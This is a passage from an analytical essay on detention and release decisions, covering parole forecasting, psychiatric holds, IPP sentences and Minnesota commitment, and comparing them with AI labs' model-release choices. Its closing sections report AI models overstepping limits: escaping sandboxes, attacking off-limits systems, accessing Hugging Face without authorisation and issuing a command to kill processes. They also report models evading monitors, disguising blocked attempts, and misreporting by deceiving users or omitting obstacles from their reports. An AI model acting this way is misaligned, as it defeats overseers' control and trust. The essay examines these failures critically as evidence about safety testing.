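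The checks are weaker for murderers. A man serving 15 years to life has no fixed date when his sentence ends, so he cannot be among the 6,784. If board members have private knowledge about such men, we could not detect it from that comparison. The study also relies on arrests, though the researchers concentrated on violent felonies partly because they thought biased policing affects those arrests least.

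### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's board

The New York estimates describe what a board could achieve if it followed a model strictly, but a board that receives a forecast weighs it with the other information it has. Pennsylvania's board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2012, following an independent review that the governor had ordered after two parolees killed two police officers. Each forecast was for an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime or no arrest, and included an indication of how reliable the model was in that case.

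Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without forecasts as they were gradually introduced. In the second half of 2012, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the prisoner. Among 14,283 people at their first hearing, the board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. Berk considered the difference too small to matter. Some of it probably arose because staff prioritized forecasts for prisoners convicted of violence, whom the board released less often anyway.

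The forecasts may have changed which prisoners the board released. Berk modelled how the board decided when it had forecasts, then applied that model to prisoners whose forecasts had arrived too late. The results suggested that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of those it had released and released 48% of those it had refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally. They imply a different decision in about 29% of cases, but his models of the board's decisions were wrong about 30% of the time, so the apparent reversals could be modelling error.

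Better evidence comes from prisoners who had no violent conviction but for whom the model confidently forecast violence. The board released 54% of them when it did not have the forecast and 39% when it did, which is consistent with members taking the warning seriously. But among prisoners with a violent conviction, the same forecast made no difference, perhaps because the board was already wary of them.

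Re-arrests fell after the forecasts became routine. Berk followed 10,381 people for two years after their release between 2011 and 2013 and looked for a sudden change in arrests at the point when the forecasts became routine. The odds of arrest dropped by about a third for violence and about a fifth for other crimes. Since fewer than 4% of parolees were arrested for violence to begin with, the drop of a third means about one fewer parolee in a hundred was arrested for violence.

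This is a large effect for such a modest change in decisions, and Berk himself says it may be too good to be true. Another change at about the same time, such as in how officers supervised parolees, could have produced the same break, though Berk had heard of none. He was also evaluating his own forecasts, so he may have been biased in their favor. The study gives some reason to think that forecasts help a board and no sign that they endanger the public, but it cannot establish how much they help.

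### What Georgia's board knew

The best case for parole boards comes from Kuziemko's study of Georgia. In her framework, the ideal release date is when another month in prison no longer prevents enough crime to justify it. A high-risk prisoner reaches that point later than a low-risk one, so a board that can tell them apart will do better than a law that gives both the same date.

It is hard to check whether a board can tell which prisoners are more likely to reoffend, because prisoners normally serve the time the board recommends. If men with long recommendations reoffend less, the board may have misjudged them, or the extra time may have changed them. Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, separated these explanations using a mass release in 1981, when Georgia freed hundreds of prisoners before their recommended dates. She could compare, for example, two men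 who had both served 18 months, although the board had recommended 20 months for one and 36 for the other. Men with longer recommendations reoffended more than others who had served the same time, so the board's recommendations contained information about risk.

The Georgia and New York results are compatible. Kuziemko's comparison shows that the Georgia board's recommendations tended to match prisoners' risk, and the men New York refused were also more dangerous, on average, than those it released. A board can rank prisoners better than chance and still hold many who are less dangerous than those it releases.

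Georgia's experience also suggests a risk in replacing parole boards with a formula. In 1998 the state began requiring people convicted of certain crimes to serve at least 90% of their sentences, which left them little hope of early parole. They broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more after release than prisoners the change did not affect. Kuziemko estimates that abolishing parole for everyone would increase the prison population by about 10% and also increase crime. A rule based only on age and past arrests might have a similar drawback, because good conduct in prison would no longer bring release closer.

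### Patients held by strict and lenient doctors

Estimating what a refused person would have done is harder if confinement itself changes people. Kuziemko found that each additional month in a Georgia prison reduced the chance of returning to prison within three years by 1.3 percentage points. Laqueur and Copus found no such benefit in New York. A study of psychiatric patients suggests that a short confinement can make some people more dangerous.

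Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy published the study in 2025 as a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab summarises it in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can hold a patient in hospital for up to five days, and a longer hold needs a court's approval. The researchers studied 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors. The doctors held 78% of the patients overall, but one held only 11% and 46 held everyone they evaluated. Chance largely determined which doctor a patient saw, so the researchers could compare the patients of strict and lenient doctors, much as Kleinberg's group had done with judges.

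The results apply to the roughly 43% of evaluated people whom a strict doctor would hold and a lenient one would release. According to Aftab, holding these patients raised the share charged with a violent crime within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Hospitalisation is meant to prevent these harms. The researchers also found that patients' earnings fell and more of them used homeless shelters, which suggests that even a few days in hospital can make someone lose a job or a home.

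The size of the effect is unclear. Aftab also quotes the researchers as linking the same 2.6-percentage-point rise in violence charges to a doctor who is only ten percentage points more likely to hospitalise a patient. Such a doctor would hold about ten more patients in every hundred, and to produce the whole rise, each of those ten would have to become about 26 percentage points more likely to face a charge. That is ten times the effect in the summary, and it is hard to believe that a five-day stay would have so large an effect.

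The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits forced treatment with saving his life, called for the paper's retraction. He argues in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* that doctors do not see patients at random. Strict doctors may work the shifts when the sickest people arrive, or a nurse may steer difficult cases to particular doctors. The researchers had excluded repeat evaluations, children and people over 65, for whom hospitals often choose the doctor deliberately. They had also checked that different doctors' patients were similar in age, race and insurance. DeBoer replies that these traits are weak evidence of how ill someone is, and he is right that a hidden difference in severity would undermine the result.

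He also objects that doctors influence patients in ways other than holding them, such as through advice and referrals. If strict doctors also give worse advice, the resulting harm is wrongly counted as an effect of hospitalisation. The method also requires that doctors can be ranked from lenient to strict, which isn't always possible, since one may worry most about suicidal talk and another about aggression. Aftab reports that the researchers tested or discussed each of these assumptions at length. He had expected to find a hidden flaw when he saw the early results, but after studying the method he concluded that the effect was real.

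DeBoer stresses that 48% of hospitalised patients had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. But the researchers compared everyone who saw a strict doctor with everyone who saw a lenient one, including the patients each doctor released. Doctors with any skill will hold the sicker patients, so this gap is no evidence that strict doctors saw sicker people than lenient ones did.

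His doubts about the numbers are harder to dismiss. Deaths and violence charges are rare, so chance could greatly affect the estimates. The study covers a single county and mostly follows people for three months, and it may miss benefits that came later or don't appear in official records. The result needs repeating elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

DeBoer also complains that readers treat the study as a case against all involuntary treatment, and he cites Aftab's headline as an example. The study provides no evidence about patients whom nearly every doctor would hold. Aftab's practical advice is narrower than his headline. He recommends letting a patient go if some competent doctors would hold the patient and others would not. If a hospital became slightly more or less willing to detain people, its decisions about these borderline patients would change first.

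## Long-run records of indeterminate detention

Pennsylvania's doctors need a court's approval to hold a borderline patient for more than a few days. A prisoner about whom experts are similarly divided can be held for decades under an indeterminate sentence, because every review may end in the same cautious refusal. This can lead to over-confinement, which means holding people whom the authorities could release without exceeding the risk they accept in others. A type of prison sentence in England and Wales and a commitment programme in Minnesota have both run long enough to show how over-confinement builds up.

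### Imprisonment for public protection

Parliament created the sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) in 2003, and courts in England and Wales began imposing it in April 2005. According to the prison and probation service (HMPPS, 2025), it was for high-risk offenders whose crime could carry a life sentence but was not serious enough to justify one. The judge had to decide whether the offender posed a significant risk of serious harm to the public by committing further crimes from a list of 153 violent and sexual offences. If an adult already had a conviction for a listed crime, the judge had to assume that the risk existed unless this would be unreasonable. A judge who found the risk had to pass an indeterminate sentence.

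Some of these prisoners resemble the Baxstrom patients, because nobody had really made a forecast about them. In 2008 Parliament removed the presumption and gave judges discretion. It also limited the sentence to people who would serve a minimum term of at least two years or had a conviction for one of the more serious violent or sexual crimes.

The judge set the minimum term, known as the tariff, at half the prison term the crime would otherwise have earned, as Thomas explains in *Indefinite jail terms are indefensible*. After the tariff, the prisoner stays in prison until the Parole Board is satisfied that his confinement is no longer necessary to protect the public. He then lives in the community on licence, under supervision and conditions, and the probation service can recall him to prison. Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice who campaigns for these prisoners, cites one person with a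 nine-month tariff who has served 20 years.

Ministers had expected the sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population, but courts imposed it more than 8,000 times. Parliament abolished it in December 2012 because judges were using it more widely than intended, often with short tariffs. The change did not apply to anyone already serving it. In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee called the sentence "irredeemably flawed" and recommended resentencing everyone subject to it, but successive governments refused because they thought resentencing would endanger the public.

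The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) reported 2,329 IPP prisoners on 31 March 2026, of whom 896 had never been released and 1,433 had returned on recall. By 30 June, the Ministry's figures were 856 and 1,415. Its latest count, in *Offender management* (2026), is 832 never released at the end of September. The table also draws on figures that ministers gave to the UK Parliament.

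| Date | Never released | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2012 | 6,078 | Not given |
| 30 June 2015 | 4,614 | 426 |
| 31 March 2024 | 1,180 | 1,616 |
| 31 March 2025 | 1,012 | 1,532 |
| 31 March 2026 | 896 | 1,433 |
| 30 June 2026 | 856 | 1,415 |
| 30 September 2026 | 832 | Not given |

Alex Norris, the justice secretary, told MPs in September 2026 that 99% of the prisoners who had never been released were past their tariff and that 80% had served at least ten years beyond it, according to the Law Gazette. A tariff is based on how much punishment the crime deserved, so nearly all of these prisoners are now held only because of a prediction about what they would do if released. They may still be dangerous, since a tariff doesn't measure future risk.

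The number of never-released prisoners fell by an eighth in the year to June 2026. If it kept falling at that pace, about 520 would remain in March 2030. The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail* revealed that the ministry had also projected at least 520 for that date. The ministry made its projection before 30 August 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence during the current Parliament. The government has not yet said how it will do this.

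Some of the original sentences were also unsound. The Justice Gap's *Appeal judges overturn six indeterminate sentences* describes men sentenced when young, three of whom had been in custody for more than 15 years. The body that investigates miscarriages of justice had referred three of the cases because the sentencing judges might not have given enough weight to the men's age and immaturity. One man, Jay Davis, received a new sentence of 18 months. The same body is reviewing more than 150 other cases.

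### Minnesota's commitment programme

Minnesota's commitment programme for sexual offenders opened in its present form in 1994. Courts can commit people to it indefinitely after prison, and its stated purpose is treatment. By 2015 the state was holding more than 700 people. It had fully discharged nobody and had provisionally discharged only three people to live outside under supervision. Wisconsin, under a similar law, had fully discharged more than 100 people over the same period.

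Detainees sued, and in *Karsjens v. Jesson* (2015) a federal judge, Donovan Frank, ruled the programme unconstitutional after a six-week trial. He found that it was holding people who no longer met the legal criteria for commitment. The law did not require regular risk assessments, so the state often didn't know which detainees still met the criteria. Even when officials knew that someone no longer met them, the law didn't require them to seek that person's release. The law provided for less restrictive places, but too few existed.

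An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2017. It held that Frank had applied too strict a test, since the law needed only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and protecting the public was one. Officials' conduct would have violated the detainees' rights only if it "shocked the conscience", and the court found that it did not. The decision settled a constitutional question and is not evidence that every detainee was still dangerous. Minnesota fully discharged its first detainee in 2016, while the appeal was pending.

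A programme that assessed each person carefully might still release very few, but fully discharging no one in 21 years would be correct only if all of the hundreds of people held, including those who had grown old inside, had remained too dangerous to live unsupervised. The committed group was presumably more dangerous than the Minnesota offenders whom courts had declined to commit, few of whom reoffended sexually, but the difference was probably too small to justify holding everyone in the committed group.

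### Visible and invisible mistakes

One crime led to much of the growth in Minnesota's programme. In November 2003 a man abducted and killed Dru Sjodin, a student in North Dakota, six months after he left a Minnesota prison. Minnesota officials had decided before his release not to refer him for commitment. After the killing, the state began referring far more offenders, and its legislative auditor later reported that the number of people in the programme had nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2010. The killing was evidence that officials had misjudged one man, but not that the hundreds of others the state went on to commit were more dangerous than previously thought.

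Politicians intervened in releases too. In 2013, after critics attacked the planned provisional discharge of a serial rapist, Minnesota's governor told officials to oppose any further discharges until the legislature had reviewed the law.

A similar controversy arose in England in January 2018, when the public learned that the Parole Board had decided to release John Worboys, a taxi driver serving an IPP sentence for drugging and sexually attacking women passengers. Two of his victims challenged the decision in court, and the judges quashed it because the board had not looked into evidence that he had attacked many more women. The board's chairman resigned under pressure from the justice secretary. Worboys later admitted crimes against four more women, so the objections were well founded. But they could arise only because the board had decided to release him, and no one would have noticed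 if it had mistakenly refused to release someone that week.

*Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes the case of Niki Dean Haycock, who received an IPP sentence in April 2006 for offences that the law on IPP did not then cover. He spent almost three times the legal maximum for his offence in custody, nearly 18 years longer than he would have under a correct sentence. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. Anyone could have found this purely legal error by comparing the date and type of his offences with the statute, yet it took two decades. A wrong prediction is much harder to find because there is no document to check it against.

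The Independent's editorial *The nightmarish catch-22 at the heart of a burning injustice* suggests that the Parole Board errs on the side of caution because it does not want the blame for crimes by people it frees. The editorial offers no evidence about the members' motives, and the board does release many people. HMPPS reports that in each of the past five years, about 45% of oral hearings for never-released IPP prisoners have ended in a release decision. The pressure to avoid blame is easier to see in politics. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) includes Burnham's promise to end the IPP sentence, but most of it concerns other prisoners whose early release he was stopping. He said he understood and shared people's anger about such releases.

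### Proving safety from inside prison

Doubt works against the prisoner at an IPP hearing, whereas at a criminal trial doubt about the facts benefits the defendant. The release test does not mention a burden of proof, but it requires the board to be satisfied that confinement is no longer necessary, so the board must refuse release if it cannot tell.

Suppose 100 prisoners come up for release. The evidence clearly shows that 20 are safe and 20 are dangerous, but is inconclusive for the other 60. If the state had to prove danger, 80 would go free, compared with only 20 if the prisoners had to prove safety. The evidence and the board's skill are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who has the burden of proof. Frank found that Minnesota law required detainees to make the initial case for their own release, and that it set a stricter standard for releasing people than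 for detaining them.

This rule matters more when there is less evidence, and conduct in custody is weak evidence of how someone will behave outside. Temporary release for a day or a weekend is one way to get better evidence. Prisons in England and Wales allowed more than 105,000 temporary releases in the first three months of 2026, and fewer than 0.5% ended in a failure such as a late return. However, only 4,155 people out of a prison population of about 86,000 were given temporary release. Staff presumably chose prisoners they already trusted, so the failure rate may not be as low for other prisoners.

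Most IPP prisoners have instead had to show change by completing courses on subjects such as violence, drugs or sexual offending. In the early years the prisons had too few places on these courses. Three men took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012) that parts of their detention after the tariff had been arbitrary. The state had made release depend on reducing their risk and had then left them for long periods without the courses they needed. One of the men had a nine-month tariff, which left almost no time to finish a course before it expired, even if a place had been available at once.

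Completing a prison course may also be weak evidence that a prisoner has become safer. In 2017 Mews, Di Bella and Purver evaluated the main course for sexual offenders in England and Wales for the Ministry of Justice. Over about eight years, 10% of the men who had taken it committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of similar men who had not. The researchers matched the groups on recorded facts, so an unrecorded difference may explain the gap, but they found no sign that the course reduced reoffending. Prisons replaced it. For years, then, prisoners could improve their chances of release by completing a course that apparently did not make them safer, and those who could not get a place looked more dangerous than they were.

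Lack of access to suitable prisons has been another obstacle. In October 2024, about 30% of IPP prisoners were in a prison that did not suit the next step in their sentence plan. This has improved, and Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending* (2026) summarises a letter in which the minister put the share in appropriate prisons at around 90%. Inside Time's *New Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) Annual Report and Action Plan* (2026) adds that the service is paying for more psychological assessments of prisoners who have stopped making progress. These assessments strongly influence the board, and Ellis and Day, in *Modest but welcome progress in the long journey for IPP reform*, complain that they receive too little outside scrutiny. Overcrowding may undo some of the progress. The government plans to convert offices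 and unused space in prisons into cells, and the Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) warns that rehabilitation will suffer.

Long detention can itself produce the behaviour that counts against a prisoner. The Howard League's *Ending the detention of people on IPP sentences* (2025) reports that people serving IPP sentences harm themselves more often than other prisoners, and that 94 had killed themselves in prison by March 2025. In late 2024, 233 people serving the sentence were in hospital for psychiatric treatment. Thomas White, who received an IPP sentence for stealing a mobile phone, went to hospital after 13 years, during which he had set himself on fire. When he recovers he must return to prison, still without a release date. People with serious mental illness may have been more likely to receive the sentence, so we can't assume it caused every case. But a board that sees a disturbed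 man after 13 years inside may be unable to tell whether his disturbance made him dangerous or is a result of his detention.

Some prisoners refuse to take part in the parole process because they have lost confidence in it, and in a House of Lords debate the former judge Lord Hope asked how many (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A prisoner who refuses courses and interviews gives the board no new evidence, and since doubt counts against him, he will almost certainly stay in prison. The board then knows even less about him at his next review.

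An expert group led by Thomas and convened by the Howard League proposed that when doubt kept the board from releasing someone at once, it should have to set a release date within two years and list what the authorities must do to make release safe by then. The board could still reconsider if new information emerged. The group hoped that a fixed date would lead prisoners who had stopped cooperating to start again. The main objection is that the date might arrive while the person is still dangerous. In Westminster Brief's *IPP Sentences* (2025), a minister rejects any step that would put the public at risk and insists that the board must find each prisoner safe before release. The minister would accept no risk from these prisoners, although the state releases people with fixed sentences every day without asking whether they are safe.

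### Recall

Between June 2015 and June 2026, the number of IPP prisoners who had never been released fell by 3,758, but the number in prison on recall rose by 989, offsetting about a quarter of that fall.

The size of the recalled population depends on how many people return each year and how long they stay. In 2023 there were 658 recalls, and people released again that year had spent an average of 27 months back in prison. If 658 people a year each stay for two and a quarter years, about 1,480 will be in prison at any one time. The actual number at the end of 2024 was 1,569. Halving either the number of recalls or the length of stay would eventually halve the recalled population, even if the board's judgment of each person stayed the same.

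The rules require a link between the behaviour that worries the probation officer and the person's original offence. The Howard League's group, which included a probation officer and a former vice-chair of the Parole Board, argued that this link is often weak. In most areas, it said, officers recall anyone who is late for the curfew at a probation hostel, sometimes after the person has come back. Senior officers who do not know the person make many of the decisions outside office hours. The group also thought changing someone's medication or clarifying a condition could often have resolved the problem.

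A breach that sounds trivial can still matter. *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences* (Shead, 2026) mentions Tracey Connelly, whom the authorities recalled over a relationship she had not disclosed. Connelly had gone to prison for causing or allowing the death of her baby son, and her boyfriend, who was living in the home at the time, was also convicted over the death. Her secret relationship was therefore close to the circumstances of her crime, whereas most people's secret relationships have nothing to do with public safety.

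Recalls of IPP prisoners fell 31%, from 619 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The minister presented this as progress, but far fewer people were left to recall. A law passed in 2024 ended the licences of 1,742 people on a single day that November, and the number on licence in the community fell from 3,018 at the end of 2023 to 891 at the end of 2025. Recalls per 100 people on licence rose from about 21 in 2023 to about 38 in 2025, so the fall in the total is no evidence that probation officers had become more lenient. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they had become stricter either, because the people whose licences ended had mostly lived outside for years and were the least likely to return to prison.

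Recall has grown for other prisoners too. Pact (2026), a prisoners' charity, calculated from official figures that there were 101.6 recalls for every 100 releases in England and Wales in the first three months of 2026. In the spring of 2012 there were about 19. Recent early-release schemes and short, automatic recalls have pushed up the ratio, so it is a poor guide to how often IPP prisoners return. Many other prisoners go back for only 28 or 56 days, whereas an IPP prisoner must usually satisfy the board again. Since late 2024 ministers have been able to release some recalled IPP prisoners without a hearing, but by September 2025 had used this power for only 50 people.

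### Serious further offences

Failing to recall a released prisoner can be disastrous. Joseph McCann received an IPP sentence in 2008 and later left prison on licence. When a court jailed him for burglary in 2018, probation staff failed to recall him on the IPP sentence, so he got out automatically in February 2019 without needing the Parole Board's approval. Over two weeks that spring, he abducted, raped or otherwise attacked 11 women and children, the youngest aged 11. Applying the recall rules, which campaigners consider too strict, would have protected these victims from him.

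The Parole Board regularly reports that fewer than 1% of the people it releases are later charged with a serious further offence, which includes murder, rape and other grave violent and sexual crimes. HMPPS gives a figure of under 0.5%, but it counts convictions among everyone under probation supervision. Many of those people never committed a serious crime, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk from released IPP prisoners.

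Critics of the sentence take the low rate as a sign that the board could release many more people. Its defenders reply that the rate is low because the board refuses to release dangerous prisoners, and would rise if the board released people more readily. They can add that those still in prison are, on average, harder cases than those who left years ago. In Westminster Brief's *Imprisonment for Public Protection*, a minister points out that without the IPP sentence some of these prisoners might have received life sentences, and would still have to pass the same test for release.

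Both readings fit the figure because it covers only the people released, while the dispute is about those refused, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a board accepts a 5% risk of a serious further offence, and releases 900 people with a risk of 0.5% and 100 with a risk of 4%. On average, between eight and nine of the 1,000 will offend, a rate below 1%. That record would be the same whether the prisoners it refused had a risk of 4.5%, and so should have been released by the board's own standard, or a risk of 20%, and were rightly held.

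The average can also mislead people about the highest risk a board will accept. A board with a rate below 1% can still release people whose risk is well above 1%, as in the example, where it released 100 people with a 4% risk. Recall may also keep the rate down by preventing some grave crimes, though the rate doesn't show how many.

If the 832 people who have never been released offended at the same rate as those already released, freeing all of them would lead to at most about eight charges for a serious further offence. If their rate were 10%, it would lead to about 83 charges, each involving at least one victim. Keeping all 832 in prison would then prevent those crimes, but it would also hold about 750 people who would not have committed one.

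To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need to follow people who were released after the board had refused them parole, as they did in New York, where many sentences run out. England and Wales has no equivalent group because IPP sentences never run out. If Parliament ends the sentence by giving the remaining prisoners release dates, some will get out without ever having satisfied the board that they were safe, and researchers could count how many commit a serious offence.

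## How AI developers have decided on release so far

An AI developer can check some of its predictions by observing how the models it releases behave in real use. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released one powerful model with restrictions, shelved another, and withdrew a third from its own staff before letting them use it again. Three decisions by one company are a small sample, but we can ask, as researchers have about parole, how often the assessors missed a danger or restricted something harmless, and whether their tests predicted what happened later.

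### Thresholds, tests and system cards

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies accountable. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

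These thresholds measure what a model can do. A parole board cares more about what a prisoner is likely to do, since nearly any adult can hurt someone. A model that crosses a threshold can still go on sale if the safeguards are good enough, so the company also tests whether the model deceives users, exceeds its instructions or helps attackers. It publishes the results of these behavioural tests in a system card, a long safety document released with the model.

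The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that sets no probability. American commitment laws were just as vague when Monahan reviewed them in 1981. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release, which a parole board could hardly do when another prison releases someone. The competitor must have released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and the adjustment must not raise the overall risk.

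### GPT-6 Astra, released with limits

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It kept many Astra training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a standard test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that had not been publicly known.

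OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got it first, and paying customers and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions during use and can stop a task. This resembles release on licence, in which a prisoner is freed under conditions and supervision.

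OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the behavioural tests behind the release decision. Most ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, to measure the model's own tendencies.

| Situation | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety reviewer has just blocked an action | Retrying or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets an access barrier during office work | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
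| A very hard hacking exercise with an off-limits system nearby | Attacking the off-limits system | 55% | 0% |
| Office work, with rules on when to ask permission | An outcome such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | A flag for serious misconduct | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The figures in the last row come from the most realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra continue them in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one case, Astra used a password-like key without authorisation to read workplace messages. With so few flags, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's rate is low, but a million such tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags.

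Outside tests were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks. OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was the safer of the two, so a claim that one model behaves better than another may hold only for the situations in which they were compared.

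The system card also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It writes down less of its reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, citing its better record of respecting restrictions in tests. But the monitors are there partly in case those tests are wrong, so weaker monitoring matters most when the test results are unreliable.

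### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it did so because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users what it had done. Mint reports that the model had improved in that it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI found it hard to make a model more persistent without also making it more willing to do things nobody had approved.

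The news reports give no failure rates or cut-off, so outsiders cannot tell how far short GPT-6.1 fell. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. Without a published cut-off, outsiders cannot tell whether the newer model had the fault to a much smaller degree or OpenAI lowered its standard.

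thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and tasks more demanding as models improve. That seems right as far as it goes, though the shelving is still evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release that the company had planned and wanted.

### The long-horizon model, withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on a single problem for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access, and they soon saw behaviour that the pre-deployment tests had not caught.

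In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It was open about this in its comments to the user.

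Earlier models had stopped when they met such barriers, so tests designed for them gave little warning. OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

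One of those low-severity cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The low rating may be fair if nothing valuable was running there. But if OpenAI rated the incident by its outcome, it treated a lucky result as evidence of safety, and a model that behaved the same way would get a worse record if its command didn't time out.

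OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks. This resembles recalling a parolee and releasing him again, as well as the short supervised releases that Schwitzgebel recommended for offenders whom psychiatrists could not assess in custody. But a few weeks with selected users is a short follow-up compared with most studies of released prisoners and patients, which ran for years.

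### Dangers that OpenAI missed

The most serious incident of the year happened during a test, before anyone had made a decision about release. In July 2026, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They set up unauthorised ways of communicating and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

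Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. This is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own safeguards and already knew what they had to catch. OpenAI also designed the hacking exercise in the table above in response to the incident. Sol, which the company had already released, attacked the off-limits system in more than half the runs.

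The number needed to detain, used earlier to weigh the burden on the people held, is based on the assumption that detention prevents the harm. Restricting a model may not prevent harm. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company even though OpenAI had not released them for the task they were doing.

A smaller failure followed on 20 September, when a research model in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language *OpenAI внедрила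 систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. As CIOL points out, someone or something must still notice the problem and give the order, and in September most of the delay came after the alarm.

Neither incident gives a miss rate for release decisions. To calculate one, you would need to know how many of the models that developers cleared went on to do serious harm. Developers have made few such decisions so far, and there is no agreed definition of serious harm. Some harm may also go undetected, which was a problem for researchers who relied on arrest records too. Rai reports that OpenAI is reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has warned that it may find more incidents.

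### Whether tests predict behaviour after release

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is the most direct study of this question. The researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, delete the model's last reply, have the new model write its own, and count how often the new replies break a rule. They use this as a forecast, and after release they check it against real conversations measured in the same way.

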